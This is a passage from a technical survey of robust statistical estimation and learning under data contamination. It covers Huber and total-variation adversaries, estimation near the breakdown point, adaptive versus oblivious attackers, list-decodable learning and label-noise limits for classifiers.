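The shifted uniforms from earlier, F₁ on [0, 1] and F₂ on [0.1, 1.1], have infinite KL, and 50 clean samples identify the true one with a probability above 99%. But their TV is only 0.1. When F₁ is true, the attacker adds samples spread uniformly between 1 and 1.1, and when F₂ is true, between 0 and 0.1. If 9.1% of the data is false, the mixture is uniform on [0, 1.1] in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which candidate is true, however many samples it sees.

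Compare the Gaussians with means −0.2 and +0.2. Their KL is only 0.08 nats, but their TV is 0.159, above the threshold for ε = 0.1. The attacker runs out of false samples before the gap closes, so the learner can eventually identify the true mean. How long this takes depends on the KL that remains between the contaminated distributions. The best test here is Huber's, with its cut-off log-likelihood ratios, as Chen, Gao and Ren recall in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015). For this pair at ε = 0.1, the cut-offs are at ±0.093, whereas an uncontaminated sample with the value 1 would contribute 0.4. The symmetrised KL per sample drops from 0.16 to 0.0077. For an error rate of about 2%, the learner needs:

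- 100 clean samples
- about 156 samples under the swap
- about 2,100 samples under the worst Huber contamination

As the gap between the means shrinks from 0.4 towards 0.28, the remaining KL goes to zero and the last figure grows without limit.

Other distances can give the wrong error floor. Older robust tests by Le Cam and Birgé protect against all distributions within a certain Hellinger distance of each candidate. Chen and colleagues point out that a Hellinger ball must have a radius of √(2ε) to contain Huber contamination. A learner built on these tests therefore has a guaranteed squared error of order ε instead of ε². At 1% contamination, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

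### Attackers who also remove samples

In Xu and colleagues' model, the attacker can replace the clean distribution P with any Q for which TV(P, Q) ≤ β. The attacker can therefore remove honest samples as well as add false ones, which makes it stronger than a Huber attacker with ε = β.

Two candidates are now indistinguishable exactly when their TV is at most 2β. In that case, the even mix of the two lies within β of both, and the attacker can produce it whichever candidate is true. If their TV exceeds 2β, no distribution lies within β of both, by the triangle inequality. For Gaussian means and β = 0.1, the largest indistinguishable gap rises from 0.28 to 0.51 and the floor from 0.14 to 0.25.

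The basic version of the bound from Xu and colleagues uses the overlap between the poisoned distributions. When both candidates lead to the even mix, the overlap is complete, so the error is at least a quarter of the gap, or 0.13, for every n. This floor is half the true one, because their version of Le Cam's method has a constant of ¼ where ½ is possible.

The version they recommend for applications does not reveal the floor. It separates the clean problem from the attack:

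R ≥ (d(θ₁, θ₂) / 4) · (overlap of the clean n-sample distributions + δ)

Here d is the distance between the parameters and δ is the attacker's contribution. The theorem gives δ only as a range that includes zero. With δ = 0, the result is the ordinary Le Cam bound for clean data.

For the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian, they derive a lower bound of

(1/(8√n)) · (1/√e + 2δ)

Since δ is at most the sum of two total variation distances, it cannot exceed 2. Even with δ = 2, the bound at a million samples is 0.0006, about 1/400 of the true floor for β = 0.1. As Xu and colleagues observe, the bound tends to zero as the data set grows, as long as δ grows more slowly than √n, but the learner's worst-case error does not tend to zero.

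The proof chooses the two means poorly. It holds δ fixed and sets the gap between the means to 1/√n, which is the best choice only when there is no attack. But the attacker's contribution depends on the gap. If δ stayed at some positive value while the means moved apart, the bound would grow without limit, yet the median shows that the error stays bounded. Setting the gap to about five times the budget and comparing the poisoned distributions directly reveals the error floor that a gap of 1/√n hides. Separating the two parts makes it easy to reuse existing bounds for clean data, but it discards what the attack adds.

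### Minimum-distance estimation

The learner's general defense is to choose the member of the class that best fits the observed frequencies. This is safer than choosing by likelihood, because false samples that make up a share ε of the data can change the frequency of any event by at most ε. Under likelihood, one false sample at a value that the true candidate almost never produces can outweigh thousands of honest ones.

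The method comes from Yatracos, and Chen and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Choose a finite list of candidates that comes close to every member of the class.
2. For each pair of candidates i and j, form the set of values where i has a higher density than j.
3. For each candidate, compare the probability it gives to each of these sets with the share of the data that falls in the set, and record the largest discrepancy.
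4. Choose the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

For unit-variance Gaussians, the sets are half-lines, so the learner is in effect fitting a cumulative distribution curve and measuring the error where the fit is worst.

A short argument shows why this works. Assume that the true candidate is on the list, and let s be the largest sampling error in any of the observed shares. The true candidate's largest discrepancy is at most ε + s. The chosen candidate's is no larger, or the learner would not have chosen it. One of the sets in step 2 is the one on which these two candidates differ most, and the difference there is their TV. On that set both are within ε + s of the observed share, so

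TV(chosen, true) ≤ 2ε + 2s

If the nearest candidate on the list is at distance δ from the true distribution, the bound becomes 2ε + 3δ + 2s. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 samples, s is below 0.03 with probability at least 95%. If the true distribution is on the list (δ = 0) and ε = 0.1, the chosen distribution is then within 0.26 of the true one, and this bound approaches 0.2 as the data set grows.

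The learner does not need to know ε, which is an advantage over Huber's test, whose cut-offs depend on it. The learner cannot determine ε from the data when Q is unrestricted, because some of the samples that look honest could be false ones that happen to follow the true distribution.

The modulus converts a bound on TV distance into a bound on parameter error, because the error is at most the largest loss between two members of the family within that distance. For a Gaussian mean at ε = 0.1, a TV distance of 0.2 allows an error of 0.51, compared with the floor of 0.14. The resulting bound has the right rate, but its constant is several times too large.

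With only two candidates, the procedure reduces to the Scheffé test, which counts how many samples fall where the first candidate has the higher density. Chen and colleagues prove that, when TV(F₁, F₂) exceeds 2ε, its two error probabilities add up to at most

4 · exp( −n(TV(F₁, F₂) − 2ε)² / 2 )

This formula gives no guarantee for the means ±0.2 at ε = 0.1, whose TV is 0.159. The test still works there because, if the true mean is −0.2, 57.9% of honest samples are negative, and 10% false data can lower the overall share only to 52.1%, still a majority. A learner who counts signs needs about 2,200 samples for an error rate of about 2%, only slightly more than the 2,100 for Huber's optimal test. The proof requires a TV above 2ε because it also covers attackers who remove samples, and 2ε is the true limit against them.

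Chen and colleagues build their own estimator by running one of these tests for every pair of candidates and picking the candidate that loses least often. They prove that its squared TV error has the best possible order, including the ε² term, for a wide range of classes. It suits some high-dimensional problems better than minimum-distance estimation, because the analysis can restrict the count to candidates near the truth. But its constants are worse. The error guarantee has to exceed 8ε, which is 0.8 at ε = 0.1, and TV error is never more than 1.

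Both methods become impractical in many dimensions, because the list of candidates grows too fast. A grid with ten values per coordinate has ten billion points in ten dimensions. For a Gaussian mean, taking the median of each coordinate is quick, but its error floor grows with the square root of the dimension. With 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.14 at once, for a total error of 1.4. Tukey's median, a point that is central in every direction, avoids this growth. Chen and colleagues show that its squared error has the optimal order d/n + ε², but Kamath notes that computing it is NP-hard.

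In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and four co-authors published a polynomial-time algorithm whose error floor does not depend on the dimension. False samples can move the average of well-behaved data far only by creating excess variance in some direction, and the algorithm looks for that variance. Its error floor is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which at ε = 0.1 is about 1.5 times the optimal order. Kamath reports evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the extra factor when the attacker can replace samples after seeing them.

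## As false data approach and pass one half

Most guarantees for robust estimation assume that the contamination rate stays below one half by a fixed margin. Closer to one half, the honest samples barely outnumber the false ones, and constants that most bounds ignore start to matter. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, by Peng and Neykov, gives the best possible squared error for estimating a Gaussian mean at every contamination rate below one half. The attacker sees all N samples, knows the learner's method, and replaces any k of the samples, where k is less than N/2, so the contamination rate is ε = k/N.

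### An attacker who imitates the posterior

Peng and Neykov prove that by replacing k of the N samples, this attacker can make the problem at least as hard as one with N − 2k clean samples, up to a factor of two in squared error. With N = 10,000, replacing 3,000 samples leaves the learner with the equivalent of at most 4,000 clean samples, and replacing 4,900 leaves at most 200.

Suppose the truth V is one of a finite number of candidates, drawn from a known prior. The attack has four steps:

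1. Leave N − 2k samples untouched.
2. Compute the posterior from them, which is the probability of each candidate given those samples.
3. Draw a second candidate V′ at random from this posterior.
4. Sort the other 2k samples into pairs. In each pair, toss a coin to pick one sample and replace it with a fresh sample from V′.

Given the untouched samples, V and V′ are independent draws from the same posterior. Each pair contains one sample from V and one from V′, in random order. Swapping V and V′ therefore doesn't change the probability of the learner's data, so any estimate is, on average, as far from the true mean as from the mean of V′.

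An estimate cannot be close to both hypotheses, because its average squared distance from them is at least a quarter of the squared distance between them. If the two are independent draws from the posterior, the expected squared distance between them is twice the posterior variance, which is the smallest error achievable with N − 2k clean samples. The estimate's expected error, averaged over the two hypotheses, is therefore at least half that minimum, which gives the factor of two.

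The attacker draws V′ from the posterior because such a draw is, by construction, as plausible as the truth. The untouched samples might already rule out a rival chosen without looking at the data.

Every false sample comes from a member of the hypothesis class, so this is a mimic attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the truth and doesn't use the learner's method. The attacker overwrites honest samples at random, so deleting them isn't essential. An attacker who sees N − k honest samples and adds k false ones from V′ does the same harm.

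Suppose the Gaussian pair has means +0.1 and −0.1, each equally likely, and k = 4,900. With 200 clean samples, a learner names the wrong sign 8% of the time. An attacker who draws V′ from the posterior on 200 samples draws the wrong candidate about 12% of the time. In those cases the learner can do no better than chance, so the overall error is at least 6%. In the other 88% of cases, the attacker's samples come from the true distribution and do no harm.

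The same attacker could do much more damage than this cautious attack does. From all 10,000 clean samples, the attacker can infer the true sign with near certainty and then carry out the full swap. The learner then errs 42% of the time, as often as it would with 4 clean samples. N − 2k is only an upper limit on the effective sample size, which is well below that limit when the two candidates are close.

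Posterior imitation is more useful when there are many candidates. The reduction works for any number of candidates, so Peng and Neykov can apply Fano's inequality to the remaining N − 2k samples. This recovers the factor d that two-point bounds miss. They also note that the symmetry argument is not specific to Gaussian data or squared error.

### The two terms of the error

For a mean in d dimensions and noise of variance one in each coordinate, the minimax squared error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

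d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and ε² · log( e / (1 − 2ε) )

The first term is the usual d/N with N − 2k in place of N. The second is the error floor when an attacker can replace samples. It does not depend on the dimension, and it depends on N only through ε.

The error floor, which is the lowest possible worst-case error with unlimited data, rises as ε nears one half. An attacker who replaces samples can make two candidates indistinguishable whenever their total variation distance is at most 2ε, and this limit approaches 1. In one dimension, the floor is the x that satisfies Φ(x) = ½ + ε. It equals 0.84 standard deviations at ε = 0.3, 1.28 at 0.4, 2.33 at 0.49 and 3.09 at 0.499. It grows slowly because Gaussian tails are thin. Cutting the honest samples' lead over the false ones from 2% of the data to 0.2% adds only about three quarters of a standard deviation.

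With a finite data set, the attacker can also replace at most k samples. Peng and Neykov's attacker pairs each honest sample with a draw from the even mix of the two candidates, arranged so that the two values differ as rarely as possible. If at most k pairs differ, the attacker submits the draws from the mix. Otherwise the attacker changes nothing. The number of differing pairs varies by about √N, so the proof uses a contamination rate slightly below the real one.

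In one dimension the median attains this floor too. If the attacker moves the k lowest samples far to the right, the median moves to the ½ + ε quantile of the original honest samples, which is the x above. Kotekal and Gao prove that the median also has the optimal logarithmic rate under Huber contamination when the false share is near one half.

With N = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, the two terms are:

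| False samples k | N − 2k | First term, d = 1 | First term, d = 1,000 | Contamination term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4,500 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 4,900 | 200 | 0.005 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 4,999 | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 2.4 |

Prior knowledge about the mean reduces the first term but does not change the second, the contamination term, unless it confines the mean to a small region. If the learner knows that at most s of the d coordinates are non-zero, s · log(ed/s) replaces d in the first term. For s = 5 and d = 1,000 this is about 31, so at k = 4,900 the first term falls from 5.0 to 0.16 and the contamination term becomes the larger of the two.

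The general theorem covers any star-shaped set of possible means, meaning that the straight line from some centre to any other point in the set stays inside it. The first term depends on how many well-separated candidates fit into a ball of radius r within the set. It is the r² at which the logarithm of this number equals N(1 − 2ε)r².

### A tournament that attains the rate

Peng and Neykov show that a learner can achieve this with an estimator built from majority votes. To compare two candidate means, the estimator counts each sample as a vote for the nearer one. The attacker controls k of the N votes, so the wrong candidate can win only if at least N/2 − k honest samples also fall on its side. If the true mean is near one candidate and the other is a distance r away, each honest sample falls on the wrong side with a probability that decreases like exp(−cr²) for some constant c. Provided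 r is larger than the contamination floor, the probability that enough of them do is at most about exp(−c′(N − 2k)r²), where c′ is another constant. The factor N − 2k in the upper bound comes from this exponent.

The estimator then searches from coarse to fine:

1. Start at any point in the set of possible means and lay out candidates that cover the region around it.
2. Run the vote between every pair of candidates that are far enough apart. For each candidate, record the distance to the farthest rival that beats it.
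3. Keep the candidate for which this distance is smallest.
4. Lay out a new set of candidates around the winner at half the spacing, and repeat.
5. Stop when the spacing reaches the contamination floor, or when the remaining evidence is too weak for the number of candidates.

If the mean could be anywhere, the learner first narrows the search to points that have more than half of the data within some radius R. Any two such points have at least one sample within R of both, so they are at most 2R apart.

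The tournament shows what is possible, but it is impractical because the number of candidates in each round can grow exponentially with the dimension. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, give an efficient algorithm with the optimal error rate for every ε below one half. Earlier algorithms had either a worse error or an exponential running time near one half. Their proof uses the overlap between two distributions instead of the distance between them, since overlap is more informative when the distance is nearly 1.

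### Why two different sample sizes are both right

For two candidates, the swap leaves an effective sample size of N(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 at k = 4,900. The rate for estimating a mean contains N(1 − 2ε), which is 200 at the same k. These figures seem to contradict each other, because the tournament is supposed to work against every attack, including the swap.

When ε is well below one half, the difference between the two figures needs little explanation. At ε = 0.3 they are 1,600 and 4,000, which differ by a factor of 2.5, and the rate ignores constant factors.

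Near one half, the squared factor applies to candidates less than about one standard deviation apart, whose samples therefore overlap heavily. But if the mean could be any real number, the contamination term makes the learner's error at least about one standard deviation. The learner then cannot reliably distinguish such close candidates, so the number of samples that distinguishing them would otherwise require does not affect the rate.

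When candidates are far apart, the learner can identify the true one by counting samples. At k = 4,999 the real error is about four standard deviations, although the swap formula gives an effective sample size of 0.0004, which would suggest an error of about 50 standard deviations. Two candidates that far apart produce separate clusters of 5,001 and 4,999 samples, and a learner who knows that fewer than half of the samples are false picks the larger cluster.

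(This relies on a fixed budget of k. If each sample is false with probability 0.4999, the false ones will outnumber the honest ones nearly half the time, and then counting fails.)

In low dimension, the contamination term dominates near one half, and neither sample size matters much. In the example with k = 4,900, the first term exceeds the contamination term only above about 240 dimensions. By then the error is more than a standard deviation, the candidates that matter are far apart, and N − 2k is the right sample size.

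In Kotekal and Gao's results for mean-shift contamination, where every false sample has to be a shifted Gaussian, the error does depend on the smaller figure, (N − 2k)²/N, which equals N(1 − 2ε)². A learner who can remove the Gaussian blur gets below the contamination floor, so the finer distinctions affect the error again. If the honest samples lead by one million in a data set of a hundred million, the squared error, with constants set to 1, is about 0.1 under mean-shift contamination and 1.4 when the false samples can be anything. As N grows, if the lead grows faster than √N but slower than N, the first error shrinks to zero and the second increases without limit.

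### What an attacker gains by seeing the data

Seeing the honest samples helps a blind attacker a great deal, because they carry information about the true distribution. An informed attacker already knows that distribution and learns only the chance details of the sample, such as which values happened to occur twice.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that an attacker can gain only so much from such accidents. They compare an adaptive attacker with an oblivious one, who knows the true distribution but must commit to a corrupted version of it before sampling. Their theorem covers adding, removing and replacing samples, as well as changing labels. Given any procedure that works against the oblivious attacker, the learner can defend against the adaptive one by collecting a larger data set and running the same procedure on a random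 part of it. The attacker must choose the corruptions without knowing which samples the learner will use, so tailoring them to a coincidence in the full data set usually gains the attacker little.

The larger data set needs to be of order

m⁴ · (log D)² / τ⁴

Here m is the sample size of the original procedure, D is the number of values to which the attacker could change a given sample, and τ is how much the probability of success may differ. This is polynomial in m but impractical. For m = 100, D = 2 and τ = 0.1, it comes to about 5 × 10¹¹ samples if the constant is 1. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had conjectured the equivalence but proved it only for attackers who add samples and for procedures that use the data only through averages.

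Some increase in the required sample size is unavoidable. In one task from Blanc and Valiant, the data are uniform on an unknown subset of m items, and the learner has to estimate the subset's size. Against an oblivious attacker who removes samples, about √m samples are enough, ignoring logarithms, because a smaller subset produces more repeated values, as in the birthday problem. An attacker who sees the data can delete the repeats. As long as the sample is small compared with the subset, this means removing only a small fraction of the sample. The learner then needs about m samples. With a million items, the requirement rises from roughly a thousand samples to roughly a million.

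Another task is to test whether a high-dimensional Gaussian has mean zero. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) prove that this can require strictly more samples against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. As Blanc and Valiant restate the result, some versions of the problem take m samples against an oblivious attacker who adds data and about m^(4/3) against an adaptive one, so 10,000 becomes roughly 215,000. The adaptive attacker sees the honest samples and can place false ones along or against the direction of their sum. Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that the gap disappears for efficient algorithms, because these already need the larger sample against an oblivious attacker.

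In the most extreme case, no finite sample is enough. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) constructs a class of distributions that is learnable from clean data and when an oblivious attacker adds samples, but not when an adaptive attacker adds or removes them. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem because the data can take infinitely many values, which makes D infinite for an attacker who adds samples.

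When estimating the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, an attacker who knows the true mean gains little from also seeing the samples, because creating the even mix that produces the floor doesn't require them.

### When most of the data are false

Once half of the data are false, a rival hypothesis can look as plausible as the true one, so no learner can give a single reliable answer. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) instead let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, after a similar approach to decoding badly garbled messages, and they credit the idea to Balcan and colleagues (2008).

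The limit of one half applies when the attacker can choose the false samples symmetrically. A learner who knows the source of the false data can still identify the truth when well over half the samples are false. Kotekal and Gao quote a result for the case where every false sample comes from a Gaussian shifted upwards. The lower edge of the data then reveals the true mean, even if nearly all samples are false. With a million samples, 90% of them false, the typical error would be about 0.1 standard deviations if the constant factor in the result is 1.

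Without such knowledge, the list needs at least one entry for each equally good explanation. If 90% of the data are false, the attacker can draw equal shares from nine rival hypotheses. The data then form ten clusters of the same size, any of which could be the honest one, so the list needs ten entries. In general, this attack forces a list of about 1/(1 − ε) entries, using only samples from the learner's own hypothesis class.

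An attacker who can draw from any distribution can do more, by the same method that makes two candidates indistinguishable. Take candidates with densities f₁, f₂ and so on. A data distribution is consistent with all of them if its density is nowhere below (1 − ε) times the highest of the candidate densities, because the attacker can supply whatever is missing. Such a distribution exists exactly when

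∫ max(f₁, f₂, …) ≤ 1 / (1 − ε)

For two candidates, the integral is 1 + TV, which recovers the threshold ε/(1 − ε). If no two candidates can produce the same value, the integral equals the number of candidates.

The candidates can also form a continuous range. For unit-variance Gaussians on a line whose means fill an interval of length w, the integral is 1 + 0.4w. The data can therefore fit every mean in an interval 2.5 standard deviations long at ε = ½, and 22.6 standard deviations long at ε = 0.9. At ε = 0.9, the list needs at least 12 entries to guarantee one within one standard deviation of the truth, and at least 113 to guarantee one within 0.1 standard deviations.

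### How long the list has to be in many dimensions

Whether a short list is possible in many dimensions is less obvious, because the attacker has many more directions in which to place rivals. Charikar and colleagues show that it is. If the honest data have variance at most σ² in every direction, and there are at least d/(1 − ε) samples, their algorithm returns a list whose length is of order 1/(1 − ε). One entry is within a distance of order

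σ · √( log(2/(1 − ε)) / (1 − ε) )

of the true mean, whatever the dimension. False data that resemble the honest data can't move an estimate very far, and false data that look very different end up in clusters of their own. The algorithm makes use of this by first giving every sample its own estimate and requiring all the estimates to lie in a small ellipse. False samples can influence the honest ones only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and any that change it a lot stand out and can be removed. The algorithm then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one answer per cluster.

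For Gaussian data, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, give a short argument for why a list is enough, assuming unlimited data. A mean is consistent if the data could contain a share 1 − ε of samples from the Gaussian centred there. The list is built by adding consistent means one at a time, each at least 10√(log(1/(1 − ε))) from all the others, until no more can be added. Each mean on the list has a region where its Gaussian has a higher density than any other on the list. Because the means are so far apart, each Gaussian has at least half of its probability in its own region, so each region must contain at least a share (1 − ε)/2 of the data. The regions don't overlap, so the list has at most 2/(1 − ε) entries. (The published lemma allows 4/(1 − ε).) Once the list is complete, every consistent mean, including the true one, is within the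 required distance of some entry.

That distance is large. At ε = 0.9 it is 15 standard deviations, and although the constant 10 is loose, an error of order √(log(1/(1 − ε))) is unavoidable for any list whose length is polynomial in 1/(1 − ε). For an error of at most r, Chen, Compton and colleagues prove that a list of length

L = exp( C · log²(1/(1 − ε)) / r² )

is enough, and that no learner can do with less, apart from the value of the constant C. The length does not depend on the dimension. With C = 1 and 75% false data, L is about 2,200 for an error of half a standard deviation and about 2 × 10¹³ for a quarter. Halving the error raises the length to its fourth power. This is a high-dimensional effect, since on a line the learner can cover the possible means with an evenly spaced grid, whose size only doubles.

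They also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the dimension when ε and r are fixed. But the guarantee requires more than e^L samples, a number with over 900 digits when L = 2,200. The result establishes what is possible in principle, but a practical method would need a different approach.

### Choosing from the list with trusted samples

A learner who needs a single answer must get information from outside the contaminated data. Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of samples that someone has verified as genuine. They call this the semi-verified model. The learner uses the large data set to narrow the possibilities to a list, then uses the trusted samples to choose from it.

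Very few trusted samples may be enough to choose the right entry from the list. If the list contains ten means that are ten standard deviations apart, a single trusted sample will almost certainly identify the right one. For a list of m entries, Charikar and colleagues expect to need on the order of log m trusted samples, because the chance of choosing wrongly between two separated entries falls exponentially with the number of samples. For certain prediction problems, they show that one trusted sample is enough even without a list, once the untrusted data have confined the possible answers to a small ellipse.

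The relationship also works in reverse. If a problem can be solved with j trusted samples, the learner can draw random groups of j samples from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each. A group contains no false samples with probability (1 − ε)^j, so a list of order (1/(1 − ε))^j answers very likely contains a good one. At ε = 0.9 and j = 3, the list has a few thousand answers.

The learner can choose by running another tournament, such as the one *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) describes for a restricted kind of contamination. For each pair of entries, the learner estimates the mean along the line that connects them, which is a one-dimensional problem whatever the dimension of the data. With m entries and on the order of (log m)/δ² samples, the chosen entry is at most twice as far from the true mean as the best one, plus δ/2.

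More accurate lists allow more accurate final answers. Chen, Compton and colleagues show that a learner can reach an error of r with on the order of (log L)/r² trusted samples. For 75% false data and r = 0.5, this is about 31 trusted samples in any number of dimensions, if the constants are 1. Without the untrusted data, a learner would need about 4,000 trusted samples to estimate a mean in 1,000 dimensions equally well. The reduction holds in theory, but it requires the same astronomically large set of untrusted samples.

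An attacker who imitates a hypothesis close to the true one can force the learner to rely almost entirely on trusted samples. In the swap at ε = ½ with means of +0.1 and −0.1, the list has two entries, both of which were already among the learner's hypotheses. For an error rate of 2%, the learner needs 400 trusted samples, the same number it would need without the untrusted data.

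## Contamination limits for classifiers

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. The learner sees inputs with their labels and chooses a rule from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules. Its error is the probability that the chosen rule mislabels a fresh, clean input. The learner only needs a rule whose error is below some target a, not the exact true rule. Two rules that rarely disagree are easy to confuse, but choosing one when the other is true causes little error, so the contamination rate a learner can tolerate depends on a.

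### Labels from a rival rule

Suppose rules c₁ and c₂ agree everywhere except in a disputed region, where inputs fall with probability a. A learner who picks the wrong rule then has an error of exactly a. When c₁ is true, the attacker submits inputs from the disputed region with the labels that c₂ would give them. When c₂ is true, the attacker uses the labels of c₁. In the disputed region, a share (1 − ε)a of the data has the true label and a share ε has the rival's label. If these shares are equal, the data look the same whichever rule is true. Solving (1 − ε)a = ε gives

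ε = a / (1 + a)

For a target error of 10%, the contamination limit is 9.1%. For example, suppose that 1,000 of 1,100 samples are honest and 100 are false. About 100 of the honest samples fall in the disputed region, where the 100 false samples cancel them.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) uses this technique, the method of induced distributions, to prove that no learner can reach a target error of a once ε is at least a/(1 + a). The paper allows the attacker to have unlimited computing power and know everything about the learner, but the proof needs only the simple attack above. The limit matches the Huber contamination threshold, because the total variation distance between the labelled data from c₁ and from c₂ is a, and ε/(1 − ε) equals a at the limit.

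This is also a mimic attack. Kearns and Li study a learner who must succeed whatever the distribution of the inputs. Such a learner has to allow for a source that labels inputs by c₂ and produces them only from the disputed region, and the attacker imitates that source. If the false inputs had to follow the same distribution as the honest ones, only a share a of them would land in the disputed region, and the attacker would need to supply half of the data.

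With more rival rules, the attack can succeed at a lower contamination rate. Suppose the learner sees only positive examples, as when a shop records what customers bought but not what they rejected. There are t rules and t disputed points, and each rule labels all the points positive except one, which is different for each rule. Honest positive examples fall on each of the other t − 1 points with probability a/(t − 1), and the attacker submits the excluded point equally often, so all t points look alike. This requires a contamination rate just below a/(t − 1). For rules of the form "all of these attributes are present", with 101 attributes to choose from and a = 0.1, the limit is under 0.1%.

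Kearns and Li show that a learner with both positive and negative examples reaches the target error by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest samples, if ε is below a/4 and the data set is large enough. The tolerable rate for a finite class is therefore proportional to a. However, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take a very long time. For rules that require certain attributes to be present, Kearns and Li prove that approaching the limit efficiently is at least as hard as improving the best known approximation for set cover, a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation.

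### The cost of getting close to the limit

Below the limit, true labels outnumber false ones in the disputed region, but their lead may be small. Let Δ = a/(1 + a) − ε be the distance to the limit. The lead is (1 + a)Δ as a share of the data, or about nΔ among n samples, while the random fluctuation in the counts is about √(2an). The lead exceeds the fluctuation only when n is at least of order a/Δ².

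For a = 0.1, a learner who takes a majority vote in the disputed region needs the following sample sizes to pick the wrong rule only about 2% of the time:

| Contamination rate ε | Lead of the true labels, as a share of the data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 280 |
| 0.08 | 0.012 | 4,800 |
| 0.09 | 0.001 | 720,000 |

On clean data, a single sample from the region where two classifiers disagree lets the learner decide between them, so it needs only enough data to be fairly sure of seeing one such sample.

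Larger hypothesis classes need more data. The usual measure of how large a class is is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, written d. This is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules that label every number above a cutoff positive have d = 1, because they can label one point either way but cannot label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Linear classifiers with m input features have d = m + 1. To come within a of the best rule's error rate on clean data, a learner needs on the order of d/a samples if some rule in the class is perfect, and d/a² if none is.

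In *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors show that near Kearns and Li's limit, every learner needs at least on the order of a/Δ² + d/Δ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the class of all subsets of d points, they give a learner that matches this bound. Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements can require d · a/Δ² samples. With d = 10, a = 0.1, ε = 0.09 and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is about 130,000 samples, while the fewest-disagreements learner needs about 1.2 million.

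A learner can exceed the limit by randomizing some of its predictions. If it can't tell which rule is right in the disputed region, it can label each input there at random and be wrong only half the time. The region can then be twice as large for the same error, which raises the limit to 2a/(1 + 2a), or 16.7% for a = 0.1. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for randomized rules, but their exact limit does not. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that the sample size near the higher limit is of order d · a/Δ², where Δ is now the distance to 2a/(1 + 2a). This many samples are necessary and, up to logarithms, enough for the class of all subsets of d points.

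### Random label flips

In 1988 Angluin and Laird introduced a milder model, in which each sample starts with a correct label that is flipped independently with probability ε. In the disputed region, a flipped label is the one the rival rule would give, so random flips act as a mimic attack on the labels even without an attacker. Outside that region, the flips add the same noise under both rules.

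By the channel argument for the swap, the effective sample size is at most (1 − 2ε)²n, so the number of samples a learner needs grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.4, that is a 25-fold increase. The increase can be up to about twice as large if the clean labels were perfect, because a single clean label was then enough to decide between hypotheses. In the example with a = 0.1, the learner needs about 1,000 samples at ε = 0.4, compared with 30 without contamination.

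For whole hypothesis classes, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sufficient sample size of order d/(a(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithms, which is the clean requirement, d/a, multiplied by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². Any target error can be reached as long as ε is below one half.

The learner does not even need to know that the labels are noisy. A rule with a clean error of e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

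ε + (1 − 2ε)e

Flips shrink the differences between rules without changing their order, so the rule with the smallest clean error also has the fewest expected disagreements. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that, for a broader range of label noise, training as if all labels were correct is nearly minimax optimal.

Counting disagreements for every rule may take too long, but many faster algorithms also work when labels are flipped at random. Kearns proved in 1998 that this is true whenever an efficient algorithm can work from "statistical queries", meaning estimates of probabilities instead of individual samples. This is because, when labels are written as +1 and −1, random flips multiply the average product of the label and any function of the input by 1 − 2ε. The learner can divide by 1 − 2ε to undo the effect, although this also increases the sampling error.

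An attacker who chooses which labels to flip is far more dangerous than random flips. To hide which rule is right, the attacker needs to flip only half of the labels in the disputed region, which is a/2 of the data. For a = 0.1, once 5% of the labels are flipped this way, no amount of data lets the learner pick the right rule. Random flips at the same rate would less than double the sample size the learner needs, because 90% of them would fall outside the disputed region. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), random flips allow arbitrarily high accuracy at any rate bounded away from one half, whereas in the adversarial models the paper considers, the contamination rate is essentially a lower bound on the error.

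### Attacks on one known test point

So far the attacker has tried to raise the average error. In a targeted attack, the attacker cares about only one test point, as a loan applicant might care only about the bank's decision on their own application. The attacker sees both the training set and the test point, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the training samples. The learner doesn't know which point is the target. The learner's error is now the probability that such an attack succeeds on a random test point.

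Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that the best possible error is of order dε when some rule in the class is perfect. The attack behind the lower bound spreads the risk over many rare points:

1. Take d points that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them a probability of ε/2 each and put the rest of the probability on the remaining point.
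2. In a training set of n samples, each rare point appears about εn/2 times. The attacker can afford to change εn samples, which is usually enough to overwrite every appearance of one rare point.
3. When the test point is rare, the attacker relabels all of its appearances. The labels of the other points contain no information about it, so the learner can only guess.

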